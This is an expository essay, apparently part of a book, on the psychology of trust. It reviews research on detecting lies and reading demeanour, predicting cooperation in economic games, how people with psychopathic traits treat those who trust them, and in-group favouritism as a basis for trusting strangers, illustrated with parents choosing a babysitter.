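The listener calls 394 statements lies, and 23.5 of them, or 6 percent, actually are. If the listener picked statements at random, 5 percent would be lies. Overall, the listener judges 60 percent of the statements correctly, whereas someone who believed everything would judge 95 percent correctly. Even a listener who was 68 percent accurate on both truths and lies would be wrong in nine out of ten accusations.

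Most experiments hide this problem because half of their statements are lies. With that mixture, the average judge's accusations are right 55 percent of the time. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), a reanalysis of Bond and DePaulo's data from the perspective of truth-default theory, discusses this design and the veracity effect, which is people's tendency to judge truths more accurately than lies. Because of this effect, a listener's accuracy depends partly on the share of statements that are lies. The same listener would be right 60 percent of the time among mostly honest people and about 48 percent of the time if 95 percent of statements were lies.

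Someone about to hand over their savings does better to check the particular claims on which a lot depends than to believe everything or become generally suspicious. Believing everything is risky because one undetected lie could do more harm than many false accusations. General suspicion doesn't help much, because suspicious people catch more lies but also disbelieve more honest statements, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

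### Judging witnesses by their demeanour

Courts can't presume that everyone is honest, since witnesses often contradict each other. In many common-law countries, jurors may consider how a witness behaves while giving evidence. Appeal judges also tend to defer to the trial judge on who was credible, partly because the trial judge saw the witnesses. Both practices assume that a person's manner helps show whether they are telling the truth.

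*Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection* (Levine, 2022) uses "demeanour" for the overall impression, such as confidence or friendliness, that many small behaviours create together. Levine argues that demeanour misleads people in predictable ways because some people's demeanour doesn't match what is in their minds. People may believe a confident, friendly liar or suspect an honest autistic person of deception. Levine has no visual memory, so he could not honestly give a visually detailed account of an event he had just witnessed. A juror who expected visual detail might take the lack of it as a sign of lying.

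Having twelve jurors doesn't solve this. A group can be more accurate than its members when their errors are independent, but if an honest witness naturally seems shifty, most jurors will make the same mistake. The witness may also seem less honest because so much depends on being believed.

Experts who analyse what a witness says face a similar problem. Courts in many countries admit criteria-based content analysis, in which an expert looks for features thought to indicate a real memory, such as unexpected complications or an admission of having forgotten something. Using an optimistic estimate of the method's accuracy, Brennen and Magnussen show that an expert who sets the threshold to catch 95 percent of lies will also judge 75 percent of true statements to be lies. Reducing that error to 1 percent of true statements means catching fewer than 9 percent of lies.

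A live hearing has other advantages that don't depend on reading faces. Lawyers can follow up an evasive answer, and some witnesses may be less willing to lie in front of the person they are accusing. For interviews, Brennen and Magnussen recommend letting the person give a free account and then introducing independent evidence late and gradually, so that a liar may contradict it. Levine similarly advises interviewers to investigate first, ignore demeanour and ask about details they can check.

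### Predicting who will cooperate

The parents want to know how the sitter will behave later, which isn't quite the same as detecting lies. Someone may judge character well even if they are bad at spotting lies. Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether people can predict behaviour in this way in 1993. Groups of three students who had never met talked for 30 minutes, knowing that each would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the others. They predicted one another's choices better than chance, even though anyone who meant to defect had good reason to seem cooperative.

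In *We can see inside* (2016), Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay tried to repeat this result three times. They measured accuracy with an odds ratio, which is the odds that players predict cooperation from someone who cooperates, divided by the odds that they predict it from someone who defects. A value of 1 means players cannot tell cooperators from defectors. The three attempts gave 0.90, 2.19 and 4.00. Combining these studies with Frank's and two others gave an odds ratio of 2.19, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57.

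If players expected cooperation from 70 percent of the people who will defect, an odds ratio of 2.19 means they would expect it from 84 percent of those who will cooperate. The ability is real but modest. Bond and DePaulo's judges had an odds ratio of about 1.4 for telling truths from lies. The six results also varied far more than chance would explain. Sparks and colleagues suggest that smaller groups may allow better predictions, since their one failure involved the largest groups, but one study can't establish that.

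Other experiments have found no such ability. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, had 105 students chat in groups of three for ten minutes without knowing that a game would follow. Each student then chose whether to cooperate with each of the others and guessed what the others had chosen, earning $1 for every correct guess. The students were right 109 times out of 206, compared with 108.1 expected by chance. Since 66 percent of the choices were cooperative, they would have been right 136 times by always guessing cooperation.

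The students mostly expected others to treat them as they had treated those people themselves. About 87 percent of their guesses matched their own choice towards the same person. They guessed after choosing, so they may have wanted to justify their choices, but the pattern also resembles the self-centred simulation described earlier. After allowing for the guessers' own choices, Manson and colleagues found some evidence that people with higher scores for psychopathic traits seemed to the students more likely to cooperate.

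Strangers who watched videos of the conversations did little better. Those who hadn't known about the game while watching were right 228 times out of 409, compared with about 210 expected by chance. The difference was just short of statistical significance and came entirely from guesses about the opposite sex, which nobody had predicted. Manson and colleagues also tested four gestures that an earlier team had linked to selfish choices: crossing the arms, leaning back, and touching the hands or the face. None predicted who would defect. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* reports an even worse result for the theory, that people turned down would-be cooperators as partners more often than would-be defectors.

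These studies differ in several ways, but what the players knew beforehand matters especially for trust. Frank's players knew what choice they would face, so they could discuss it and had probably formed an intention by the end of the conversation. Manson's players did not know, so they had no intention to reveal. They might still have shown signs of a generally cooperative character, but if so, the other players missed them.

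### Hearing a promise and seeing a face

*The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) separated the effects of seeing someone, talking to them and hearing them promise. The Dutch participants all knew about the game. Some met their partner in silence for ten seconds before choosing whether to cooperate or defect. Others talked for two minutes, either freely or under a rule against saying anything that their later choice could turn into a lie. After choosing, all participants estimated the chance that their partner had cooperated. The "accuracy" column in the table shows how many percentage points higher these estimates were for partners who had cooperated than for partners who had defected.

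| Before choosing | Cooperated | Accuracy | Cooperators' average payoff | Defectors' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent meeting | 24% | 2 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| Talk without promises | 43% | 16 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| Free talk | 77% | 37 | 7.0 | 7.3 |

A short look at someone's face did not help people predict whether that person would cooperate. Talk without promises may have helped a little, although the result was not quite significant. People became much more accurate when promises were allowed, and much of this improvement can be explained by who made them. Of the 61 people in the free-talk condition who promised to cooperate, 54 did so, compared with 3 of the 13 who made no promise. An observer who knew only who had promised, and expected only those people to cooperate, would have been right 86 percent of the time.

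That rule works only while some people who mean to defect are reluctant to promise. *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (Frank, Gilovich and Regan, 1993) describes an experiment in which players were told beforehand that they could make promises. In the recorded conversations, every player promised every partner to cooperate, yet players in this version of the experiment still defected more than a quarter of the time. If Frank's players could tell which promises were sincere, they must have used something other than the promise itself, such as how someone phrased it or responded to questions. Nobody has identified a sign that reliably distinguishes sincere promises from insincere ones.

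The last two columns of the table, calculated from how often pairs made each combination of choices, are relevant to Frank's theory. The payoffs in this game were exactly double those in his model, where honesty survives only if honest people can find each other often enough. Defectors earned more than twice as much as cooperators after a silent meeting, but only slightly more after two minutes of free talk. Honest people can therefore earn nearly as much as defectors without perfect lie detection, at least among 37 pairs of participants from one city. But these players couldn't choose their partners and protected themselves by defecting when they had doubts, so some defectors were probably wary people who would have cooperated with someone else.

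Honest people are thus partly recognisable, mainly from what they say when discussing a particular choice. The parents will learn more from whether the sitter promises to ring them than from her expression, although anyone who wants the job has a reason to promise this.

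## Dealing with people who lack guilt or empathy: evidence from psychopathy

A babysitter who would feel no guilt about breaking a promise can promise to ring the parents as readily as one who would. If guilt helps make people keep their promises, she should be more likely to break this one when nobody is checking. Psychologists who study psychopathy have studied people who nearly fit this description.

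Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include shallow emotions, little guilt or empathy, manipulation, impulsiveness and a persistent disregard for rules. It differs from psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose work in the 1940s shaped the modern concept, described people who seemed charming, intelligent and sane but felt no remorse and could not love. He thought some of them might never break the law.

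### Measuring psychopathy

The standard measure of psychopathy is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which the psychologist Robert Hare published in 1991. An assessor interviews the person, reads their files and scores 20 items at 0, 1 or 2. Researchers usually classify people as psychopathic if they score at least 30 out of 40. Someone could therefore be classified as psychopathic despite scoring 0 on five items, including the one for lack of remorse.

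Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues note in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (2021) that Hare developed the checklist with prisoners and gave crime more weight than Cleckley had. Three of its items concern juvenile delinquency, revoked parole and the variety of a person's offences. Outside prisons, researchers more often use questionnaires. The Levenson scale, for example, has people rate how far they agree with 26 statements, such as "I often admire a really clever scam." One part measures callous and manipulative attitudes, and the other impulsive behaviour. Scores vary by degree, so a student in the top quarter may have little in common with Hare's prisoners.

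Estimates of how common psychopathy is depend heavily on the measure. Sanz-García and colleagues combined 16 samples with 11,497 adults from the general population and estimated a prevalence of 4.5 percent, but the individual samples ranged from 0 to 21 percent. Samples assessed with Hare's checklist or its short version averaged 1.2 percent, and the rest averaged 5.4 percent. Among North American prisoners, 15.7 percent of men and 10.3 percent of women reached the cut-off for psychopathy. *Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners* notes that neither of the two main diagnostic manuals recognises psychopathy as a disorder, so there is no official diagnosis to settle the matter.

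### An imperfect natural experiment

Psychopathy looks like a natural experiment on what guilt contributes to trust. It seems to weaken the moral emotions while leaving people able to reason, understand others and look after their own interests. If so, the weakened emotions should explain any difference in how people with psychopathy treat those who trust them.

The comparison is imperfect because many studies use prisoners or patients in secure hospitals, who are more likely than other people to have a history of drug use or childhood abuse. They may also behave differently because of where they are. Balafoutas, García-Gallego and colleagues (2021), in *Psychopathy and Economic Behavior Among Prison Inmates*, ran experiments in two Greek prisons and often had the impression that inmates doubted the researchers were independent of the authorities. An inmate who suspects that the governor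 will see his choices has a selfish reason to be honest.

Impulsiveness is another complication. One person may break a promise because he doesn't mind breaking it, and another because he gives in to a temptation and regrets it later. A meta-analysis, *Executive functions in psychopathy*, found small deficits in planning and self-control, but these were linked only to impulsive and antisocial traits. In *When Do Psychopathic Traits Affect Cooperative Behavior?*, Testori, Kempf and colleagues had 314 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma online. Players with poor self-control were worse at keeping cooperation going, although they did not cooperate less overall. If a study reports only a total psychopathy score, we can't tell whether callousness or impulsiveness made the difference.

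### How people with psychopathic traits play

Rilling, Glenn and colleagues (2007), in *Neural Correlates of Social Cooperation and Non-Cooperation as a Function of Psychopathy*, scanned the brains of 30 people from an American university community as they played a prisoner's dilemma. Each played 20 rounds with each of two partners they had met, but a computer secretly made the partners' choices. The computer started by cooperating, always answered cooperation with cooperation, and answered defection with defection two times out of three.

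Across the whole group, psychopathy scores were not significantly related to how often people cooperated. Among the 15 men, those with higher Levenson scores cooperated less (a correlation of −0.58) and were more likely to defect after a round in which both sides had cooperated. A second psychopathy questionnaire did not show this pattern, and neither questionnaire showed it among the women. The high-scoring men exploited their partners more often, but they also had more rounds in which their partner exploited them or both sides defected.

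Mokros, Menner and colleagues (2008), in *Diminished cooperativeness of psychopaths in a prisoner's dilemma game yields higher rewards*, found a much larger difference. Criminal psychopaths from high-security hospitals defected more than healthy adults in a computer simulation of the game, with an odds ratio of 7.86. If healthy adults defected 30 percent of the time, for example, the psychopaths would have defected 77 percent of the time. The psychopaths also earned more.

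Whether exploitation is profitable may depend on how forgiving the other player is. *Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation* (Balbuena, Kolla and Logan, 2026) appears to describe the same study, with 24 men in each group and a computer that retaliated only after two defections in a row. In the first prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earned each player 3, while a lone defector got 5 and the other player got nothing. With those payoffs, someone who defects every other round against such a computer averages 4 per round (5, 3, 5, 3 and so on). Against an opponent that copies the player's last move, the same person averages 2.5 (5, 0, 5, 0 and so on), less than the 3 per round from cooperating throughout.

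In a trust game, the second player can take the money without risking retaliation. In *Take the Money and Run* (Ibáñez, Sabater-Grande and colleagues, 2016), Spanish students could either settle for €10 each or let a partner decide. The partner could then choose €20 each, or keep €30 and leave the first player with €5. Of the 52 partners who were trusted, 33 chose €20 each. The 19 who kept €30 scored higher on both callous and impulsive traits.

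Balafoutas and colleagues ran almost the same game in the Greek prisons, except that a partner who betrayed the first player kept €35. Despite the larger temptation, 65 percent of 46 inmates repaid a fellow inmate's trust, about the same as among the students. Inmates who kept the money averaged 41 on the callous part of the Levenson scale, and those who repaid averaged 33. More callous people tended to be less honest in both places, but the first player could infer very little from a prison record alone.

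### Choosing whom to betray

People with callous traits seem to cheat some partners more than others. Gervais and colleagues (2013), in *The strategy of psychopathy*, studied the 105 students whose ten minutes of small talk had not revealed who would defect. As Manson and colleagues summarise the results, students with higher callous scores were less likely to cooperate with partners who had interrupted them more often, and with partners with whom they had found no common ground, such as a shared acquaintance or subject of study.

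Gervais and colleagues take this as a sign that callous people defect selectively, against those who seem to offer little as future partners. The students played only once, so having an acquaintance in common could not affect their winnings, but in ordinary life it makes another meeting more likely. The interruptions are harder to interpret, because someone who keeps interrupting may seem unlikely to make a good friend, or may simply have annoyed a person who is quick to take offence.

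Good behaviour towards valuable partners could instead be part of a longer deception. *Exaggerated Intergroup Bias in Economical Decision Making Games* describes Linda Mealey's theory that some psychopaths follow a fixed strategy of cheating but cooperate when no immediate gain is available. Trusting them with a little at a time would then be a poor way to detect them. A sitter who behaves perfectly for an hour, and then for an evening, may be honest or may be waiting for a better opportunity to cheat.

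### Offers that a partner can refuse

*Economic decision-making in psychopathy* (Koenigs, Kruepke and Newman, 2010) provides perhaps the clearest comparison between guilt and self-interest. The researchers tested 47 inmates of a Wisconsin prison, 12 of whom scored at least 30 on the psychopathy checklist. They divided these men into six with low anxiety and six with higher anxiety, because many theorists think that low-anxiety psychopathy comes from an inborn deficit and higher-anxiety psychopathy from hardship or other disorders.

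Each inmate proposed how to split $10 with an anonymous prisoner in another state. In one version, an ultimatum game, the partner could reject the offer, and in the second he had to accept it. The six low-anxiety psychopaths offered an average of 52 percent when the partner could refuse, but only 25 percent when he couldn't. One of the six offered an even split when the partner had no choice, compared with 16 of the 22 inmates with low checklist scores.

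These men apparently knew that a stranger would resent a stingy offer, and were willing to pay to avoid a refusal. But when they received offers themselves, they didn't simply take whatever money they could get. They accepted just 10 percent of $1 offers, whereas the inmates as a whole accepted 52 percent. The six men don't seem to have lacked anger. With so few of them, though, one or two different choices could have changed the averages considerably.

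The broader evidence is mixed on whether possible retaliation restrains people with psychopathic traits. The meta-analysis *Social economic decision-making and psychopathy* found that people with more of these traits cooperated less, but that the other side's ability to retaliate influenced their decisions as much as it did other people's. But *Selective Fair Behavior as a Function of Psychopathic Traits* reports that people with callous traits offered strangers less even when the stranger could punish them, although the choices were hypothetical. *Mediating role of attenuated physiological arousal* likewise reports that such people made more unfair choices whether or not the partner could take revenge.

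These results can all be true. Suppose most people offer 40 percent when they can't be punished and 50 percent when they can, while callous people offer 25 and 35 percent. The threat of punishment raises both groups' offers by 10 points, but the callous group offers less either way. Self-interest would then replace only part of what guilt does.

In a long enough relationship, people with psychopathic traits may become hard to tell apart from others. Balbuena and colleagues picked 60 male students from the top and bottom quarters on the Levenson psychopathy scale and had them play a 40-round game in pairs. High scorers did not defect significantly more overall. They retaliated after 78 percent of their opponents' defections, compared with 68 percent for low scorers, and the two groups were about equally likely to defect without provocation. Balbuena and colleagues suggest that a reputation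 for harsh retaliation may discourage other people from cheating.

### Charm and conditional release

People can protect themselves from a guiltless partner only if they know they are dealing with one. Donath describes a swindler whose victims found her warm and charismatic. Some forgave her repeatedly, only to be cheated again. Donath also mentions a study in which psychopaths received higher trustworthiness ratings than other people. The students in Manson's experiment showed some sign of the same error.

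Parole boards have more experience and more information, but they may be vulnerable too. Stephen Porter, Leanne ten Brinke and Kevin Wilson (2009) examined the records of 310 Canadian prisoners. Men with high checklist scores were about two and a half times as likely as the others to get conditional release, although they did worse after release. The study relied on files, so it can't show whether these men charmed the people making the decision, which is the obvious explanation. The two groups may also have differed in other ways that affected their release. Where boards see the checklist scores, a high score could instead make release less likely, because judges and parole boards in some countries treat psychopathy as a bad sign.

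Hare's checklist partly guards against charm by requiring assessors to compare what a person tells them with official records. Parents can similarly ring a babysitter's previous employers instead of relying on how well the interview went.

### How large a minority trust can bear

Trusting strangers can still make sense when a few people never repay trust, even if nobody can recognise them. Suppose someone sends $10 to a stranger, who receives triple that amount, $30. Honest partners return $15 and the others return nothing. If *h* is the share of honest partners, the sender gets back 15*h* dollars on average, so sending the money pays as long as *h* is more than two thirds.

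The table applies this to the rates Sanz-García and colleagues report, assuming everyone above the cut-off keeps the money. The last column shows the result if a quarter of the other people keep it too.

| Group | Above the cut-off | Average return if all others are honest | Average return if a quarter of the others cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population, by checklist | 1.2% | $14.82 | $11.12 |
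| Three workplace samples, mixed measures | 12.9% | $13.07 | $9.80 |
| North American male prisoners | 15.7% | $12.65 | $9.48 |
| Homicide offenders | 27.8% | $10.83 | $8.12 |

Psychopaths alone don't stop trust from being worthwhile in any of these groups, but they can where ordinary dishonesty has already removed most of its benefit. Trust is no longer worthwhile if more than 11 percent of the population always cheats and a quarter of the rest cheat too. The workplace figure is especially uncertain because it comes from only 668 people, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 25 percent.

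The assumption that everyone above the cut-off always cheats is also too harsh, because people with callous traits seem to defect selectively. But the table also assumes that people meet at random, when cheats can seek out victims. If the 1.2 percent approach ten times as many strangers as everyone else does, they account for nearly 11 percent of approaches. They would have to approach about 41 times as many to account for a third, at which point trust stops being worthwhile even if everyone else is honest. That is unlikely in a village, but easy for someone who sends messages to strangers all day.

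Finally, the tolerable share depends on what people stand to lose. Trusting people is worthwhile on average if the chance of betrayal is less than the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. In the example, this is 5 ÷ (5 + 10), or one third. If parents think serious harm to their child would be a thousand times as bad as a weekend away would be good, they can accept a risk of no more than 1 in 1,001. Even if only a tenth of the 1.2 percent would neglect a sick child, hiring a sitter at random would be slightly too dangerous for these parents, though lending a stranger an umbrella would still be sensible.

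### Doubts about the concept

All of this assumes that psychopathy scores identify people with little guilt, which some researchers dispute. In a 2020 review, the philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, a prominent critic, argued with Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths that the evidence does not support common claims that people with high checklist scores are especially dangerous, untreatable and without conscience. One problem is that the checklist counts past offences, so it would probably predict future ones to some extent even if the emotional items contributed nothing.

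The study by Rilling and colleagues gives the sceptics some support. Its two questionnaires should have measured much the same thing, but their total scores correlated at only 0.48. High scorers also reported about as much guilt as other people after exploiting a partner. They may have felt it, or given the answer they thought was expected.

Defenders of the concept of psychopathy can point to a large body of research. Sanz-García and colleagues regard the concept as valid and useful, and cite reviews that link psychopathy to violence, reoffending and response to treatment. *Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners* cites a meta-analysis that found psychopathy among the personality traits most strongly associated with less helpful behaviour.

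The defenders have the better case about averages, since more callous people tend to cheat more in several kinds of game, among both students and prisoners. But Larsen's criticism matters when someone has to judge an individual. Most of the Greek inmates repaid trust, and their scores probably overlapped a good deal with those of the inmates who didn't. A high score is a reason to look more closely at someone's record, but it can't show that they will betray a particular person.

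### What can stand in for guilt

Guilt seems to matter most when the other person can't respond. The low-anxiety prisoners treated partners fairly if those partners could turn them down, so the partners' readiness to take offence helped keep the prisoners fair when their own consciences didn't. A person with little guilt may therefore be a dependable supplier or colleague among people who would resent being cheated and could do something about it. *Investigating social-contextual determinants of cooperation in incarcerated violent offenders* notes that even violent offenders work together in some circumstances, such as in criminal enterprises.

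Formal penalties can also replace guilt, and a callous person with good self-control may be easier to deter than an impulsive one who feels guilty afterwards but reoffends. Some people with psychopathic traits may learn less from unpleasant experiences. When a partner exploited them, the high scorers in Rilling's study showed less activity in the right amygdala, a part of the brain involved in such learning. However, one of the two analyses found this only with partners from a different group. If people with these traits do learn less, small or delayed penalties would work especially poorly on them.

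A sitter without guilt might look after a child well for months to get a good reference, but that would give her little reason to get up for the child at three in the morning if nobody could find out whether she did. The parents could give her a selfish reason by installing a monitor or asking a neighbour to look in, but without such checks the child's safety would depend on whether she cared.

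## Using similarity and group membership as reasons to trust a stranger

Parents who can't judge a babysitter's conscience may look for someone from their own church or home town. They know no more about her character than about any other applicant's, but she seems less like a stranger. The sociologist Lynne Zucker called this characteristic-based trust, because it depends on who someone is. *Interorganizational trust production contingent on product and performance uncertainty* (Schilke, Wiedenfels and colleagues, 2017), which Zucker co-wrote, distinguishes it from process-based trust, which grows out of past dealings, and institution-based trust, which relies on things like laws and certificates.

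In *Social Identity, Depersonalized Trust, and Social Cohesion*, the psychologist Marilynn Brewer gives the example of a customer who wants to be sure that a butcher's meat is safe. The customer may be a regular, have a friend's recommendation or know that the government has certified the meat. Or the customer and the butcher may both be Swedes, and the customer may be confident that the butcher wouldn't cheat a fellow Swede.

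It isn't obvious why a Swede should trust a stranger about tainted meat because the stranger is also Swedish. One explanation is that people treat resemblance as a sign of kinship. Another is that they like people who resemble them. A third is that members of a group expect one another to return favours, and know that the others expect it too.

### Faces that look like family

Relatives share genes, so evolution may have made people inclined to help their relatives and to expect help from them. A face like one's own could be a clue to shared genes. McMaster University's *Facing the truth* describes a test of this idea by the psychologist Lisa DeBruine (2002). Students played a trust game with supposed partners shown in photographs, some of which DeBruine had digitally blended with the player's own face. Players trusted unfamiliar faces only half the time, but trusted faces blended with their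 own more than two-thirds of the time. Another 24 students saw the same pictures, which didn't include their own faces, and showed no such preference. Blending in celebrities' faces didn't produce the effect either, so familiarity alone can't explain it.

Players in DeBruine's experiment were more likely to trust partners who looked like them, but no less likely to betray those partners' trust. Family resemblance therefore gave players no good reason to trust a partner.

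The effect on trust may also be fragile. In *Does Facial Resemblance Enhance Cooperation?*, Giang, Bell and Buchner (2012) made blended faces that looked more closely related to the participants than their real first-degree relatives did. Participants later recognised these faces more easily but cooperated with them no more than with other faces. The method was probably sensitive enough, since earlier experiments using it had detected effects of how trustworthy or likeable a face looked. Farmer, McKay and Tsakiris (2013) found that people see the faces of partners who have proved trustworthy as more similar to their own, so perceived similarity may be a result of trust as well as a reason for it.

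### Liking one's own or expecting something back

People favour strangers from their own university, which kinship can't easily explain. In an experiment by Martin Tanis and Tom Postmes that Brewer describes, participants knew only which of two universities their partner attended. They sent money to 66.7 percent of partners from their own university and 41.4 percent of partners from the other. They rated the two groups as equally trustworthy but expected partners from their own university to return more, apparently because they thought the norm of returning favours was stronger within the university. When participants had personal information about a partner, the difference disappeared.

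Researchers can separate liking from expectation by varying what the partner knows. Suppose a student learns that her partner attends her university, but that he doesn't know she does too. If she favours fellow students because she likes them, she should treat him just as well as if he knew. If she is counting on him to look after a fellow student, or worrying about her reputation among them, she has little reason to favour him, because he doesn't know she is one. Kajiwara et al. (2022) used a condition like this with groups based on trivial criteria. The test is based on the theory of bounded generalized reciprocity, which holds that people help members of their group because they expect help in return from the group as a whole, though not necessarily from the person they helped.

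*In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) combined the results of many experiments and found that people cooperated more with insiders than with outsiders, a small to medium difference (*d* = 0.32). If choices towards the two groups follow similar bell curves, a randomly chosen decision towards an insider would be more cooperative than one towards an outsider about 59 percent of the time. Favouritism was stronger when both partners knew they shared a group than when only one did, as the expectation theory predicts. It was also stronger when partners chose at the same time than when one could see the other's choice first. A player who has seen the partner's choice has less need to guess it from the partner's group.

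Liking may explain part of the difference too. In a dictator game, one player divides some money and the other can only accept, so the first player can't expect anything in return. Balliet and colleagues still found some favouritism in such games (*d* = 0.19), but less than half as much as in games where each player's result depended on the other's choice (*d* = 0.42).

They also concluded that people favour insiders rather than trying to harm outsiders. A later experiment, *Playing nice in the sandbox*, suggests that people distrust outsiders. It grouped 344 people by their taste in painters. In a round before the grouping, their average trust in a random player was 0.559. Afterwards, it was 0.573 for insiders and 0.455 for outsiders, so nearly all the difference came from lower trust in outsiders. However, trust might have fallen between rounds for other reasons.

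### Favouring compatriots in private

People may favour members of their own group because they want a good reputation within it. *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies* (Romano, Balliet and colleagues, 2017) tested this with nationality as the group. Participants in 17 countries played trust games with a compatriot, a foreigner or someone of unknown nationality, and the researchers varied whether participants' reputations were at stake. Participants trusted compatriots more, and concern for reputation increased trust and cooperation in every society.

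*National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with 18,411 people playing a prisoner's dilemma. Each participant had 10 units of money, each worth two and a half minutes of the average local wage, and could give any number of them to a partner, who would receive double. Participants made 12 such decisions. For half of these decisions, the researchers said they would publish the choices online under a pseudonym, while the rest would stay private.

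People gave more to compatriots than to foreigners or unidentified strangers in all 42 countries studied, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. The average difference across countries was modest (*d* = 0.22). Publicity made people more generous to everyone, but they favoured compatriots about as much in private as in public, which suggests that they weren't doing so only to protect their reputation.

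A pseudonym on a website is a weak substitute for a reputation among neighbours, so the result doesn't show that gossip is unimportant in a village. Most of the money was also hypothetical, although paying people in three of the countries made no detectable difference. But five other experiments had similar results. Romano et al. (2017) found that people cooperated more with both insiders and outsiders when their reputation was at stake. Concern for reputation therefore seems to be a good reason to expect decent conduct from almost anyone, but it doesn't seem to explain well why people treat members of their own group better.

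Reputation within a group also works only if people distinguish a member who refuses to help a known cheat from one who refuses to help an honest person. In *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, Tateishi and Imada (2026) describe the evidence on whether people do this as mixed.

People's expectations of their partner remain a plausible explanation, because participants in the 42 countries expected compatriots to give more, and these expectations correlated with favouritism. Still, group membership doesn't always matter. *Conflicting identities and cooperation between groups* (2025) reports a prisoner's dilemma among people in a mentoring programme, who could be paired with someone from their own centre or from another. Sixty-eight percent made the same choice for both, 16 percent favoured their own centre, and 16 percent favoured the other.

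### Mistaken beliefs about a group

A belief about a group can influence trust even when it is wrong. In *Discrimination In A Segmented Society*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) studied Israeli Jews whose families came from either Europe and America or Asia and Africa (the "Eastern" group). In a trust game, players systematically distrusted men of Eastern origin. Dislike should also have led players to give these men less in a dictator game, where trust doesn't matter. There was no sign of this, so Fershtman and Gneezy attributed the distrust to a mistaken stereotype. In an ultimatum game, a different stereotype led players to favor Eastern men, presumably because they expected these men to reject a poor offer.

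Only men discriminated in this way. Men also favoured their compatriots more than women did in both of the international experiments.

A mistaken negative stereotype can last a long time because distrust prevents people from learning that they are wrong. Someone who never lends to members of a group never finds out how many would have repaid. People correct overly favourable stereotypes faster because they lose money by relying on them.

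### Ethnic diversity and social trust

Trust is slightly lower on average in more ethnically diverse places, as we might expect if people trust those who resemble them. *Ethnic Diversity and Social Trust* (Dinesen, Schaeffer and Sønderskov, 2020) combined 1,001 estimates from 87 studies and found a correlation of −0.0256 between diversity and trust, after controlling for the other factors each study measured. Even if differences between places made up 10 percent of all variation in trust, diversity would account for less than 1 percent of those differences.

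Ethnic diversity was about twice as strongly related to trust in neighbours as to trust in people in general. The relationship was nearly three times as strong when researchers measured diversity by neighbourhood rather than by country. Part of this could be arithmetic. Suppose people would trust 70 percent of neighbours from their own ethnic group and 60 percent of the others. Someone with one neighbour in ten from another group would trust 69 percent of their neighbours, and someone with five in ten would trust 65 percent, even though both are equally willing to trust members of each group.

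People in diverse places also trusted their own group slightly less, which arithmetic can't explain. Dinesen and colleagues take this as support for the political scientist Robert Putnam's theory that people in diverse areas withdraw from social life in general. Fewer friendships between neighbours would also mean less gossip and less pressure on anyone to behave well. Theories that attribute lower trust to competition between groups fit these results poorly. They predict that diversity will lower trust in outsiders, but that relationship was the weakest of all and was not statistically significant.

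Minorities tend to be less trusting and to live in more diverse areas, and allowing for this reduced the link between diversity and lower trust by about a third. Allowing for poverty and crime changed it little. But nearly all the studies were observational, so they can't rule out that less trusting people end up in diverse places for other reasons. A field experiment in the Norwegian army provides better evidence about contact. Recruits who shared a room with members of ethnic minorities for eight weeks trusted minority partners more in later games, though few neighbours have such close contact.

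### One nature and many groups

Even if people have much the same nature, and identical consciences, they can treat insiders and outsiders differently if they expect different behavior from them. In Frank's game, a person prone to guilt does better by cooperating only if the other player is more than two thirds likely to cooperate. Suppose she puts the chance at 75 percent for members of her own group and 60 percent for outsiders. Allowing for guilt, she expects a payoff of 3 from cooperating with an insider and 2.75 from cheating one. With an outsider, she expects 2.4 from cooperating and 2.6 from cheating. She will therefore cooperate with the insider and cheat the outsider, although she would feel equally guilty about cheating either. If outsiders make the same calculation about her, they will cheat her too, and both sides will conclude that they were right to distrust each other.

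People also belong to many groups at once. Brewer and Roderick Kramer had groups of six people share a pool of points that would run out if everyone took too much. Each group included people from two social categories, such as students and older residents. Participants cut back more when the instructions stressed something all six had in common, such as where they lived, than when the instructions stressed the two categories. In a later experiment, some participants learned that their own category had been taking more than the other. When the pool ran low, these participants took an average of 5.20 points if the instructions had stressed the categories, but 3.46 if the instructions had stressed the whole group.

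In another study, by Brewer, Nancy Buchan and others, people in six countries could put money into a local pool or a larger one. The researchers doubled the local pool and shared it among 4 people, and tripled the larger pool and shared it among 12. On average, people gave more to the local pool. Each dollar given locally returned 50 cents to the giver, compared with 25 cents from the larger pool, so favouritism may not be the only reason they did.

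The comparison between a national and a worldwide pool is fairer, because both returned 25 cents. In most of the countries, people gave somewhat more to the national pool, but Russians and Iranians gave more to the worldwide one. Brewer argues that people in these authoritarian countries had little trust in national institutions, and that a shared nationality wasn't enough without that trust. The later study of 42 nations gives this little support. It found no relationship between the rule of law and favouritism towards compatriots, and its Russian participants favoured compatriots more than average (*d* = 0.32).

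The readiness to favour a group is probably part of human nature. *Mere Membership* (Dunham, 2018) reviews evidence that children show many such biases from early in development, as soon as they belong to any group. Dunham argues that they can't have learned all of these biases from rich experience of the groups. Consistent with this, the advantage for compatriots varied little among the 42 nations. How much people gave overall varied more, from 34 percent of their money in Japan to 49 percent in Bolivia.

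Favouritism seems to vary more in strength when researchers look beyond nationality and industrial societies. Hruschka and Henrich (2013), in *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism*, report reliable differences between populations in how much people favour family, friends and community over strangers. Ross and Pisor (2025), in *Perceived inequality and variability in the expression of parochial altruism*, conclude that generosity restricted to one's own group is not universal and depends on local conditions, including whether people feel that other groups treat them unfairly. People may therefore be born ready to divide the world into "us" and "them", but they learn from others who belongs to "us" and what members owe each other. Someone who trusts a stranger because they share a religion or home town is relying mostly on what they have learned,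 which a visitor can easily misjudge.

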